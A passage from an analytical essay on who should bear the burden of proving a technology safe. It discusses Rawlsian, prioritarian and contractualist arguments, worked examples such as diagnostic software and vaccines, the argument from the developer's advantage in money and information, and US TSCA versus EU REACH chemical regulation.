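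Later writers often merge the difference principle and the maximin rule anyway. Shrader-Frechette lists Rawls among those who treat the two as equivalent. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on testing search engines, uses the name "difference principle" for the maximin rule. It defines the principle as the preference of someone who does not know which share he will get and so picks the allocation whose smallest share is largest.

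The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains why Rawls could not derive the difference principle directly from maximin. In a society that guarantees everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and otherwise maximizes average well-being, the worst position is tolerable, so Rawls's conditions for using maximin do not hold. His main argument against such a society was based on reciprocity. Once everyone has the minimum, the rich may gain at the expense of the poor, whereas under the difference principle they may gain only in ways that also help the poor.

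Shrader-Frechette compares two societies of 1,000 people each. In the first, 100 people do miserable and dangerous work and have a utility of 1 each, on a scale that goes up to 100. The other 900 don't work and have 90 each, so the average is 81.1. In the second society, everybody takes a turn at the work and has a utility of 35. Someone who maximizes the average prefers the first society, and someone who follows the difference principle prefers the second.

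Nothing in the example is uncertain, although she presents it as a dispute between expected utility and maximin. Everyone knows who does the work and how it feels. The objection to the first society is about what 900 people may demand of 100 others. She also admits that her assumptions favor her side. If taking turns left everyone with a utility of only 2, the difference principle would still select the second society, because 2 is more than 1. Few people would go that far. *Prioritarians* take a less extreme view, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines as maximizing a total that gives extra weight to the well-being of the worst-off group.

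### Three tests for a diagnostic tool

Suppose a company develops software that helps doctors diagnose a disease. With present methods, 4 in every 1,000 patients suffer serious harm from a wrong diagnosis. The software cuts this to 2 for 95 percent of patients but raises it to 10 for the other 5 percent, whose scans look unusual. The average falls to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4. Among 100,000 patients, the software prevents 190 cases of serious harm in the larger group and causes 30 more in the smaller one.

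Hospitals might also use the software only for the larger group, if they can tell the groups apart, or the company might build a more cautious version that works equally well for everyone.

| Serious harm per 1,000 patients | Larger group (95%) | Smaller group (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Software for everyone | 2 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Software for the larger group only | 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
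| Cautious version for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the regulator looks only at the average, the company has to prove that the software causes less harm overall than current methods. A trial on a representative sample of patients could show this, and the software would pass.

If the regulator requires that no group be made worse off, the company needs separate results for each group. The two alternatives meet this requirement, but the software for everyone fails because the smaller group's rate rises from 4 to 10.

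If the regulator asks for the best prospects for the worst-off, the company has to compare the software with other options as well as with current practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives a formal version of this test, in which a decision rule passes only if no other rule would give the worst-off group a higher expected utility. Here the test selects the cautious version, even though its average is worse than that of the software for everyone. Nobody can examine every possible alternative, so a regulator would have to limit the comparison to methods that hospitals could realistically use.

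A prioritarian regulator would give an injury in the smaller group more weight than one in the larger group. If the regulator had to choose either present methods or the software for everyone, it would reject the software only if that weight were more than 190/30, or about 6.3, times as great.

Without the cautious version, the difference principle ranks present methods and restricted use equally, because the highest rate is 4 under both. The economist Amartya Sen proposed breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, which favors restricted use. Such ties can be common. *Pessimistic Evaluation* reports that 83 percent of the entries in a 2021 search-engine competition tied when judges scored them only by their worst result.

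The second and third tests also differ in their starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that Rawls measured gains from an equal division, not from what each person has now. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 rural patients and 4 in every 1,000 city patients are harmed at present, and different software would change these rates to 12 and 5. A regulator who lets no group become worse off must reject the software, and so protects the city patients' advantage by denying an improvement to rural patients, who are in much greater danger. The difference principle favors the software over present methods.

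### Finding the worst-off

The people a technology harms may not be the worst-off. If the 5 percent with unusual scans were mostly rich, they might be better off than other patients in almost every other way. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) asks whether the worst-off patients are the sickest or those with the lowest social and economic status. He favors the second answer because Rawls's principle is about people's overall position in society.

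Rawls identified the least advantaged by their income and wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind people who take a full part in working life, and he left the care of severely disabled people to other principles. This makes his definition awkward for medicine. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, separates the rule for distributing a benefit from the measure of who has how much of it. Critics such as Sen accept that justice requires attention to the badly off, but they would measure what people are able to do, because a disabled person with an average income may be able to do much less with it than others can. Until the regulator chooses a measure, the developer does not know whose prospects to study.

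The developer also has to study the right outcome. Buijsman discusses an experiment in which designers adjusted mortgage software to treat black applicants more equally. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 percent to 1.46 percent, and the number of black applicants who received loans rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But the rate of false positives, meaning approvals of people who could not afford the loan, rose by 362 percent. Buijsman thinks it plausible that black applicants ended up financially worse off as a group. He is partly guessing, because the experiment did not measure this, but a company that reported only approval rates would have overlooked the possibility.

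Even separate results for each group are averages. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that tests of this kind are Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. The diagnostic tool's rate of 10 in the smaller group might mean that one fifth of its members face a rate of 42 and the rest a rate of 2. The company could divide the patients further, but it would soon have too little data. In a trial of the software with 10,000 people, the smaller group would have 500 members. About 5 of them would suffer harm, compared with an expected 2 under present methods. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the decision would depend on who has the burden of proof.

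### A justification for each exposed person

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from individuals rather than groups. He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it, not to have others expose them to risk. He then looks for a rule about when someone may override it, and revises the rule each time he finds a counterexample:

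1. *The benefits to anyone outweigh the risk.* This would let a factory enrich a whole country while its neighbors bear all the danger to health.
2. *The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk.* This would end road traffic, since a stranger's driving endangers me and does nothing for me.
3. *Alternatively, people expose each other to the same risk and all of them benefit.* Drivers can now share the roads. But someone who lives near one factory and uses the products of another has no such arrangement with the second factory's neighbors.
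4. *The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This covers the two factories. It would also allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society.
5. *The system must also be equitable.* Hansson accepts this version as a preliminary answer.

The class society that leads him to the fifth rule closely resembles Shrader-Frechette's first society, and he rejects it without any appeal to uncertainty.

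Hansson says his rule changes the standard of proof. Ordinary risk analysis requires showing that the total benefits outweigh the total risks, while his rule requires showing why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith. Unlike maximin, the rule also suggests who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. If Ms. Smith has a right unless somebody justifies overriding it, she keeps it when the justification is inconclusive.

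It is less clear what a single developer could prove under the fifth rule. The company with the diagnostic software cannot show that a whole society shares risks fairly. It could claim that the patients it harms benefit from other medical technologies, but almost any company could say that about almost any product. The rule is usable only if the regulator specifies the system, for example by asking whether the hospital's other tools give these patients an advantage.

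Respecting Hansson's right can also lead to more expected deaths. He describes a gas leak in a factory that only one repairman can fix. If the repairman goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would expose 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send him. Many people would find it hard to accept ten expected deaths for his sake, though they might also hesitate to order him in. It would make a large difference if he volunteered.

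### Consent and harms that money cannot repair

Consent is the simplest way to justify a risk to the person who bears it, but patients with unusual scans have to know that their scans are unusual. They may still choose the software, perhaps because it gives an answer sooner, and they then have much less to complain about. Shrader-Frechette argues that informed consent is harder to obtain when nobody knows the probabilities, which makes fair procedures more important under uncertainty than under known risk.

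Getting everyone's consent is impossible when a technology's risks spread beyond its users. Hansson points out that requiring actual consent would let any resident of a town ban driving and any driver ban coal fires in return. One can ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions, but he doubts they would reach agreement, because reasonable people follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty.

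A developer might offer to pay for any harm instead of proving that there will be none. Compensation can be enough for a farmer who loses a crop, as long as the company can afford it. If someone dies, money may help the family, but the person with the strongest complaint never receives it. Nor can any sum restore what a patient loses to permanent brain damage. So where a technology might cause death or severe permanent injury, a promise of compensation is a poor substitute for evidence of safety before people use it.

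### Prospects beforehand or fates afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. Each person objects on their own behalf, and many small complaints do not add up to a large one. A contractualist would therefore save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

Risk complicates this, because a person's complaint can be about the chances he had or about what happened to him. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging people's prospects beforehand, known as the *ex ante* view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells his main example and criticizes the view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

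- The first saves every child but paralyzes one of the child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 percent chance of none.
- The third protects 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

Let a healthy life be worth 10, a life with one paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. For any single child, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so Frick would choose the second. About 1,000 children will die, but we could tell each child's parents that the choice was the best one for their child at the time. Frick rejects the third vaccine because nobody could say this to the 1,000 named children who would die under it.

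On the *ex post* view, people's complaints depend on what actually happens to them. Those who die have a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralyzed leg, which favors the first vaccine. Scanlon originally took this view but has since changed his position, and he credits Frick's work.

Rüger replies by changing the third vaccine example slightly. Doctors have tested all the children and know that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has destroyed the list of their names. Every child's prospects are now as good as with the second vaccine, so Frick has to allow it. Rüger finds it hard to see how losing a list could make the vaccine acceptable.

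He also imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot the one hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, or fire at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure them. Disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists would spare that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth 250/26 (about 9.62) if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 247.5/26 (about 9.52) if he fires at the others, so the *ex ante* view recommends killing the one hostage.

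The diagnostic software raises the same problem. As long as nobody can tell which patients belong to the smaller group, the software lowers every patient's risk from 4 to 2.4 per 1,000, so each has a reason to accept it. Once a test identifies the group, its members face a risk of 10 per 1,000 and can object. A company that defends the software by appealing to each patient's prospects therefore has a reason not to look for vulnerable patients. Frick discusses a vaccine for which such a test exists but is very expensive, and thinks doctors may give the vaccine without testing if there are justifiable limits on what they can spend. By that reasoning, a developer that appeals to everyone's prospects should have to show that it looked for vulnerable groups as far as it reasonably could.

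Actual outcomes give little guidance about the software. Some patients suffer serious harm with or without it, and each victim's complaint is equally strong, so the choice depends on adding up the victims on each side, which contractualists do not want to do. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general dilemma. Contractualists can hardly justify the risks of most public policy if actual outcomes count, but if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

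Followers of the difference principle must likewise choose whether to judge by people's final outcomes or by their prospects. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) imagines a society that can either give Alice and Bob 2 each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 5 and which gets 1. The certain 2 is better if we judge by final outcomes, because the coin toss always leaves somebody with 1, but the coin toss is better if we judge by prospects, because it has an expected value of 3 for each of them. Gustafsson says that Rawls favored judging by prospects.

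Compensation may be the best reason not to rely on people's prospects alone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a patient's improved prospects fully answered their complaint beforehand, it is hard to see what the company would be paying for later. It seems more plausible to judge whether a company may sell a product by people's prospects, and to base what it must pay afterwards on what actually happens to them.

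### Does Rawls's principle apply to single products?

Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to the "basic structure" of society, the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and the advantages of cooperation. Gustafsson stresses this limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rawls expected legislators to apply the principle when they organize the economy and property. The principle also concerns income, wealth and positions of power, not injuries from a faulty diagnosis. A society could satisfy it through taxes and public services and still allow a product that harms a minority.

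Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and help to shape it, so a society cannot live up to these principles if only its government follows them. This is a good reason for companies to care about the worst-off, but it does not show that every product has to benefit them. The taxes from a hundred products that each make the rich a little richer might pay for hospitals that help the poor far more than banning the products would.

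A stronger reply is that the burden of proof is part of the law. Legislators can ask which rule for approving products gives the least advantaged the best prospects over many products and many years. If the possible losses are financial, approving products on their average effect and combining this with redistribution may well serve them best. The case for making developers prove safety for each group is much stronger when a product could cause death or permanent injury, because taxes cannot redistribute those losses. The right Hansson proposes and the contractualist's demand for justification also apply to individual acts, so the claims of exposed people do not depend on how widely Rawls's principle applies.

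### When waiting hurts the worst-off

Concern for the worst-off can also be a reason to deploy a technology sooner. People with a fatal, untreated disease are worse off than almost anyone, and they may die while a developer gathers more evidence.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) applies this argument to AI systems far more capable than people, considering only the interests of those now alive. Its simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing aging and disease. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

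Bostrom's more detailed models allow for a delay while researchers make the technology safer. Some delay is often best in these models, but he argues that the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick or poor. They have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may die before a safer launch. If the worst-off deserve extra weight, the best date for society as a whole is probably earlier too.

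How far priority for the worst-off moves the best date for superintelligence depends on who counts as worst-off. Bostrom considers the view that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that age. On this view, the young have something to lose and the old do not, so priority for the worst-off favors the young's interest in waiting. The argument also assumes that the new medicine would reach poor people. In introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

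The 97 percent figure also depends on judging people's prospects before a launch rather than their fates after it. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and to give the rest 1,400 years each. Everyone's life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Very few people would accept that launch, and someone who judges by fates can easily explain that this is because nearly everyone would die.

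The argument about delay is much stronger for a technology whose risks fall only on the people who want it. Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose, and nobody imposes a natural disease. But a regulator who stops a dying patient from taking an experimental drug is doing something to that patient, and should have to give reasons the patient could accept. The risk of being sold a useless or painful treatment may be reason enough, but the mere chance of an earlier death often won't be.

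Regulators can respond with staged access, in which the people with the most to gain use the technology first. In the earlier example, rural clinics could adopt the software at once, which would cut their rate of harm from 20 to 12, while city hospitals kept their present methods and their rate of 4. The developer would have to prove that rural patients benefit, not just that patients benefit on average, and could try to extend the approval as results came in.

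Staged access does not work if early use endangers everyone else. Hospitals cannot keep a contagious live vaccine within the group that needs it, and nobody could launch a superintelligence for the elderly alone. Launching early for the sake of an 80-year-old would also impose the risk on a 10-year-old who has time to wait, while a delay may take away the 80-year-old's only chance. Both can claim to stand to lose the most, so a rule that favors the worst-off does not settle the burden of proof until someone decides between them.

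## The argument from the developer's advantage in money, information and control

A pesticide company knows what is in its product and can pay a laboratory to study it. A farm worker who develops cancer twenty years after spraying the product may not remember its name. The company has more money, more information and more control over the evidence. This *resource advantage* looks like a reason to make the company prove its product is safe, even to someone who rejects maximin and gives no special priority to the worst-off.

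An advantage does not obviously create a duty. Courts do not normally ask a rich litigant to prove more than a poor one. People who argue from the developer's advantage may mean that it is unfair to expect the weaker side to prove harm, that the developer can produce the evidence more cheaply, or that nobody will look for the evidence unless the developer needs it. These arguments often appear together but support somewhat different rules.

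### Shrader-Frechette's case for protecting the public first

Shrader-Frechette begins with the fungicide ethylene dibromide. American assessors established in 1973 that it caused cancer in animals or people, but gathering the data and following the procedures for regulation took more than a decade. Meanwhile the fungicide turned up in bread, flour and cereal, in amounts that assessors thought could cause up to 200,000 cancers a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced limits, manufacturers switched to methyl bromide, an unregulated close chemical relative. She expected the rules for methyl bromide to take another decade. If officials have to prove harm one chemical at a time, a manufacturer can keep avoiding regulation by switching chemicals.

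She concludes that a regulator who cannot reduce both producer risk and public risk should put public risk first. The benefits of a particular technology may outweigh this presumption, but the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to favor the producer. She gives eight reasons, several of which concern resources. The public has less money and information to protect itself with. People who fall ill can rarely use their legal rights, because they would have to prove what caused the illness. She also argues that producers should bear most of a technology's risks and costs because they receive most of its benefits.

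She illustrates the public's weakness with an accident in Michigan, where a toxic flame retardant got into cattle feed. Strong evidence of contamination existed by September 1973, but even local newspapers printed no detailed articles about it for two more years, and the large Detroit papers printed none for four. When reporters interviewed a farmer, they checked the story with the state's agriculture department and its farm bureau, and both denied it. Nine million people ate contaminated meat. The farmers had evidence, since their animals were dying, but they could not get anyone in authority to accept it. The case shows that leaving proof to the victims can fail even when the harm is obvious. It is less relevant to approving new products, because the contamination was an accident.

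The premise about benefits is true of only some technologies. A factory's neighbors may breathe its smoke and gain nothing from it, but patients usually gain far more from a good antibiotic than its manufacturer does.

Shrader-Frechette argues that a company does not deserve a criminal defendant's presumption of innocence, because that presumption exists to protect the more vulnerable side. A defendant faces prison or death and is much weaker than the state prosecuting him. With a hazardous technology, the public is the weaker side and has more to lose. If a regulator rejects a safe product, the company mainly loses money, whereas people may die if the regulator accepts a dangerous one. The reason courts protect defendants is therefore a reason to protect the public from companies. She adds that civil courts, which ask only what is more likely than not, do not favor one kind of mistake over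 the other in this way.

This seems right as a reply to the analogy, and one could add that refusing a permit does not punish or accuse anybody. But the reply compares the company's money with the public's lives and leaves out the patients who may die if the regulator wrongly rejects a drug or vaccine. The developer is also not always the stronger side, since a lone inventor may face objections from a large competitor.

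Shrader-Frechette also considers the objection that everyone gains from a prosperous industry. She compares it to the claim that abolishing slavery would ruin the economy of the South, and says that people must not serve merely as means to other people's ends. The comparison is too strong for most industrial risks. Her test is more useful. It allows a company to expose some people to more danger than others if the company shows that this benefits everyone, including the people in more danger. An economic argument can pass this test, but only with evidence that the gains reach the people who bear the risk.

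One of Shrader-Frechette's examples shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. In 1987 the EPA proposed to limit emissions from steel mills' coke ovens. Industry assessors replied that even the agency's upper estimate, one additional cancer for every 1,000 residents over their lifetimes, would raise the cancer rate by only 2 percent, which was too little for epidemiologists to detect. Shrader-Frechette calls the claim about detection false because government epidemiologists typically find risks of one in a million. The assessors were probably right on this point, since estimates that small usually come from extrapolation. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, cites a calculation that an experimenter would need three million exposed animals and three million controls to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than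 one animal in a million.

A risk that nobody can detect may still be serious. In a town of 50,000 people, one additional cancer per 1,000 residents is 50 cancers. Neither the residents nor the mill could ever prove whether the mill had caused 50 additional cancers, so whichever side had to produce direct proof would lose.

If the only reason to put the burden of proof on the mill is that residents cannot afford scientists, the government could hire scientists for them and leave the burden where it was. That would not help where even good scientists cannot settle the question. In those cases, the better argument for putting the burden on the mill is that it imposed the danger and the residents did not choose it, as in Hansson's account of the right not to have others expose us to risk. This argument would apply equally if the mill were poor and the town rich.

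### The party that can produce the evidence most cheaply

Lawyers often say that a party should prove the facts that it is in a special position to know. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) gives several examples from American law. If goods are damaged in a warehouse, courts presume that the warehouse was negligent, because its staff can more easily find out what happened. In the tax court, taxpayers have to disprove the government's claim that they owe more, because they have the records. A debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, which is easy for anyone who kept the receipt. But the principle has limits, since people who sue for fraud usually have to prove what the defendant knew.

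Hay and Spier explain such rules with a simple model, in which "burden of proof" means the burden of production. A plaintiff and a defendant dispute whether the defendant was negligent. Both know what the evidence shows, and either could settle the question by presenting it. If the plaintiff has the burden, she presents the evidence when it shows negligence and otherwise gives up, so the defendant never has to present anything. If the defendant has the burden, he presents the evidence only when it clears him, and the plaintiff never presents anything.

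The court reaches the right verdict in both cases, so the burden affects only the expense. To keep the expected expense down, the court should give the plaintiff the burden if

probability of negligence × plaintiff's cost < probability of no negligence × defendant's cost.

Hay and Spier suppose that people take proper care 90 percent of the time and that evidence costs the plaintiff 50 percent more than the defendant. If the same figures applied to a certain kind of chemical, one in ten would be harmful, and presenting the evidence might cost the manufacturer $2 million and its critics $3 million. With the burden on the critics, the expected cost would be 0.1 × $3 million, or $300,000. With the burden on the manufacturer, it would be 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.8 million. The critics should have the burden even though their evidence costs more, because most of the chemicals are safe and the critics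 would not bother to challenge those.

Now suppose this chemical closely resembles a known carcinogen, which raises the probability of harm to 60 percent. The expected cost becomes $1.8 million if the critics have the burden and $800,000 if the manufacturer has it, so the burden should move to the manufacturer. With the original figures, the burden should move if the warning sign is more than six times as likely with a harmful chemical as with a safe one. Courts reason in much the same way about a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Careful surgeons almost never leave one behind, so the surgeon has to explain. On this account, cheaper access to the evidence is a fairly weak reason to make developers prove the safety of every product, but a strong reason once there is a specific sign of danger.

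The result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know what the evidence shows. When nobody has tested a group of ten chemicals, the critics cannot save money by investigating only the harmful one. They would have to test all ten for $30 million, while the manufacturers could do it for $20 million. If the critics cannot raise the money, the harmful chemical stays on the market. The model leaves out the resulting harm because it assumes that the court always gets the right answer.

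A court order making the manufacturer hand over the results in its files does not remove its advantage. Hay and Spier point out that the other side may have to sift through piles of documents, many of them worthless, because it has no reason to believe what the manufacturer says about which ones matter.

In *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, Parisi and Frezza would generally give the burden to the "cheapest evidence producer", the party with a comparative advantage in providing truthful evidence. They also answer the objection that nobody can prove a negative. I would have to account for every moment of my life to prove that I have never signed a contract promising something, but I can prove that I drove carefully before an accident by showing what I did. They concede that proving care can be harder than proving carelessness when care requires many precautions, because a single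 omission is enough to show carelessness.

No number of studies can show that a chemical will never hurt anybody, though one good study can show that it causes cancer. A regulator can avoid demanding the impossible by saying in advance which tests it wants, and choosing tests that a company can run. In 1984 the National Research Council, part of the American academy of sciences, drew up a list of 33 laboratory tests. According to Wagner, it thought that as few as 11 could be enough for chemicals to which people have limited exposure, and one or two for a first screening.

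### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

Wagner argues that American liability law gives manufacturers a reason not to study the safety of their products. People who sue over an illness generally need scientific studies to show that the product more likely than not caused it. The manufacturer is in the best position to carry out those studies, and if it doesn't, nobody else is likely to, which leaves the victims without a case. A manufacturer that does carry them out and gets bad results has produced evidence that can be used against it in court. Wagner calls these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

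Careful testing does not reliably protect the manufacturer either. Some states excuse a company that did all the research the science of the day allowed, but others do not, and victims usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that the company's research was not good enough.

Wagner thinks the market does little to correct this. Consumers tend to assume products are safe, and they can seldom trace a cancer to something they used decades earlier. A cancer study cost between $2 million and $4 million in the mid-1990s, and once a company had shown that a chemical was safe, its competitors could sell the same chemical without paying for the study. A manager who cut the testing budget might well have moved to another job before anyone fell ill. Regulation sometimes made matters worse, because a company that reported a worrying result to the EPA could expect demands for more tests or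 a long proceeding about restrictions, while a company with nothing to report usually escaped attention.

The philosopher Carl Cranor has also connected burdens of proof with asymmetric information. A company has to find out what its product is good for in order to sell it, but it can sell the product for years without finding out what harm the product does. If the law then requires proof of harm before any intervention, decisions are based on much better evidence about the benefits than about the harms.

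This argument is stronger than the one from easy access because it does not assume that the evidence already exists. Hay and Spier note that if a court knows a defendant could easily have cleared himself with perfect evidence, it can infer from his silence that the evidence was against him. But the court can infer nothing from the silence of a company that never ran the study, just as nobody could say which presumption would be more accurate with Solum's shredded files. A rule that makes the company lose when there is no study, however, gives it a reason to run one before the dispute begins.

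The argument covers only uncertainty that testing could remove. Wagner calls this "preventable" uncertainty and distinguishes it from "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which no feasible experiment could remove. For example, scientists cannot ethically feed a suspected carcinogen to people, so they test it on animals and have to guess how far the results apply to humans. A burden of proof can give a company a reason to run the animal study, but it cannot make that guess more accurate. If doubt remains after every reasonable test, ruling against the company needs a justification other than its incentive to investigate.

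*Access to Evidence in Private International Law* (Parisi, Pi and Guerra, 2022) shows that the incentive also depends on who gets to see the results. In the paper's example, a driver is considering a dashboard camera, which costs $1,000 including storage. If an accident causes a $10,000 loss, the footage may clear him or incriminate him. The paper compares four legal systems, which differ in who must prove negligence or care and in whether the victim can demand the footage.

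| Who has the burden | Can the victim demand the footage? | Benefit of the camera | Cost of the camera, including added liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Yes | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Victim | No | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Driver | Yes | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Driver | No | $3,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, for example, the camera lowers a careful driver's chance of being held liable from 20 to 10 percent, which is worth $1,000. It raises a careless driver's chance from 40 to 80 percent, which costs $4,000 on top of the camera's price. The driver therefore doesn't buy the camera in the first system, buys it in the last, and is indifferent in the other two.

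The paper's calculation assumes that the driver is equally likely to have been careful or careless, but it does not multiply the benefits and the added liability by one half. With that correction, the benefit is $500 in the first two rows and $1,500 in the other two, while the costs, in row order, are $3,000, $1,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The ties disappear, and the driver buys the camera only if he has the burden of proof and can keep bad footage to himself.

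*Investing in Private Evidence* (Parisi and Guerra, 2022) concludes that protecting private evidence from the other side would bring more of it to court. That may be good policy for dashboard cameras but would be strange for toxicity studies. Footage of a collision matters mainly to the people in it, while a study showing that a solvent causes birth defects matters to everyone who handles the solvent. Secrecy is also unnecessary to encourage research if the company cannot sell the solvent without a study, because the company then has to do the research even if it must publish the results, although it may still prefer to do no more than the law requires.

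The burden of proof can also affect what evidence people collect. Parisi and Frezza expect people who must prove their own care to record their own conduct, and people who must prove someone else's negligence to record the other party's. A factory that had to prove its emissions were harmless would put monitors in its chimneys. If its neighbors had the burden, they would put monitors along the fence, where it is harder to tell one factory's smoke from another's.

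### Chemicals in the United States and the European Union

If manufacturers choose ignorance, they should know less about products they can sell without first proving them safe. The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 provides a test of this prediction. It covers most industrial chemicals but not drugs or pesticides, which have their own laws. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to find that it presented or would present an unreasonable risk. To order a company to test one, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might present such a risk or might expose many people. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests. As Sachs (2011) points out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle*, the act did not require any routine assessment of chemical risks.

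Wagner reproduces the National Research Council's estimates from 1984 of how much was known about different groups of substances.

| Group of substances | Enough data for a complete health assessment | No toxicity data at all |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 18% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 10% | 38% |
| Food additives | 5% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 2% | 56% |
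| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 0% | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 0% | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 0% | 82% |

Drugs and pesticides, which generally needed approval before sale, were much better studied than industrial chemicals, as Wagner's argument predicts. The law may not explain the whole difference, because people swallow drugs and a drug company has to know what its product does to the body to sell it. American companies could sell most cosmetics without approval, yet there were more data on cosmetic ingredients than on industrial chemicals. The last three rows may be better evidence of a weak incentive. Companies had tested the chemicals they produced in huge quantities no more thoroughly than the rest, although more people were presumably exposed to them.

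The agency did little to close the gap. Wagner reports that by 1989 it had received complete test data on only six chemicals and had not finished assessing any of them. Only about 17 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety, and the agency placed some restriction on roughly a tenth of the new chemicals it reviewed. By the late 2000s it had required tests on about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market. In the act's first forty years, the agency used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five substances or groups of substances. One was asbestos, but a federal court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991 because the agency had not justified it well enough.

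Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA now has to rule on each new chemical before a company can sell it, and it can order tests more easily. It also has to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, and it can't consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. But it still has to establish an unreasonable risk before it can restrict an existing chemical.

The industry says the change has been considerable for new chemicals. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 hearing at which Richard Engler, a chemist speaking for a coalition of manufacturers, said the agency now finds that the vast majority of new chemicals may present an unreasonable risk, and restricts them. He said these include some biodegradable substances that qualify for the agency's own list of safer ingredients.

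National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the EPA falling further behind its deadlines on existing chemicals. A court had ordered the agency to complete ten risk evaluations by December 31, 2026, and it still had to propose rules for fourteen chemicals. Another court had sent back its rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. The agency thus has to defend its decisions against both sides.

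Both houses of Congress worked on changes to the act in 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) describes a House draft from January under which the EPA could find that a new chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the harm was "more likely than not". This would change the standard of proof. If the agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new solvent will cause unreasonable harm to workers, it can now reasonably say that the solvent may present an unreasonable risk, but under the draft it could not. The manufacturer would probably also win if there were too few data to estimate the chance.

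The Senate's draft, which followed in February, concentrates on new chemicals and leaves the evaluation of existing ones largely alone (Marrapese, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026). Both drafts would renew the fees that companies pay toward the agency's work, which were due to expire on September 30. At the March hearing, Michal Freedhoff, who had run the agency's chemicals office under President Biden, warned that some of the Senate's wording could stop the agency from getting data it needs. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026).

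The European Union took a different approach in its 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, which follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply safety information, and the requirements grow with the quantity. The rule applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. The last deadline for registering old chemicals was in 2018, and by then companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. REACH remains in force in 2026. The European Commission planned to propose a revision by the end of 2025 but did not do so in time.

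The contrast between about 200 substances and more than 20,000 supports the claim that companies produce data when they cannot sell without them, but it exaggerates the difference because the two figures measure different things. The American figure covers chemicals that the agency ordered companies to test. The European figure covers registrations, which may rely on old studies or on inferences from similar substances, and officials examine only some of the files in detail.

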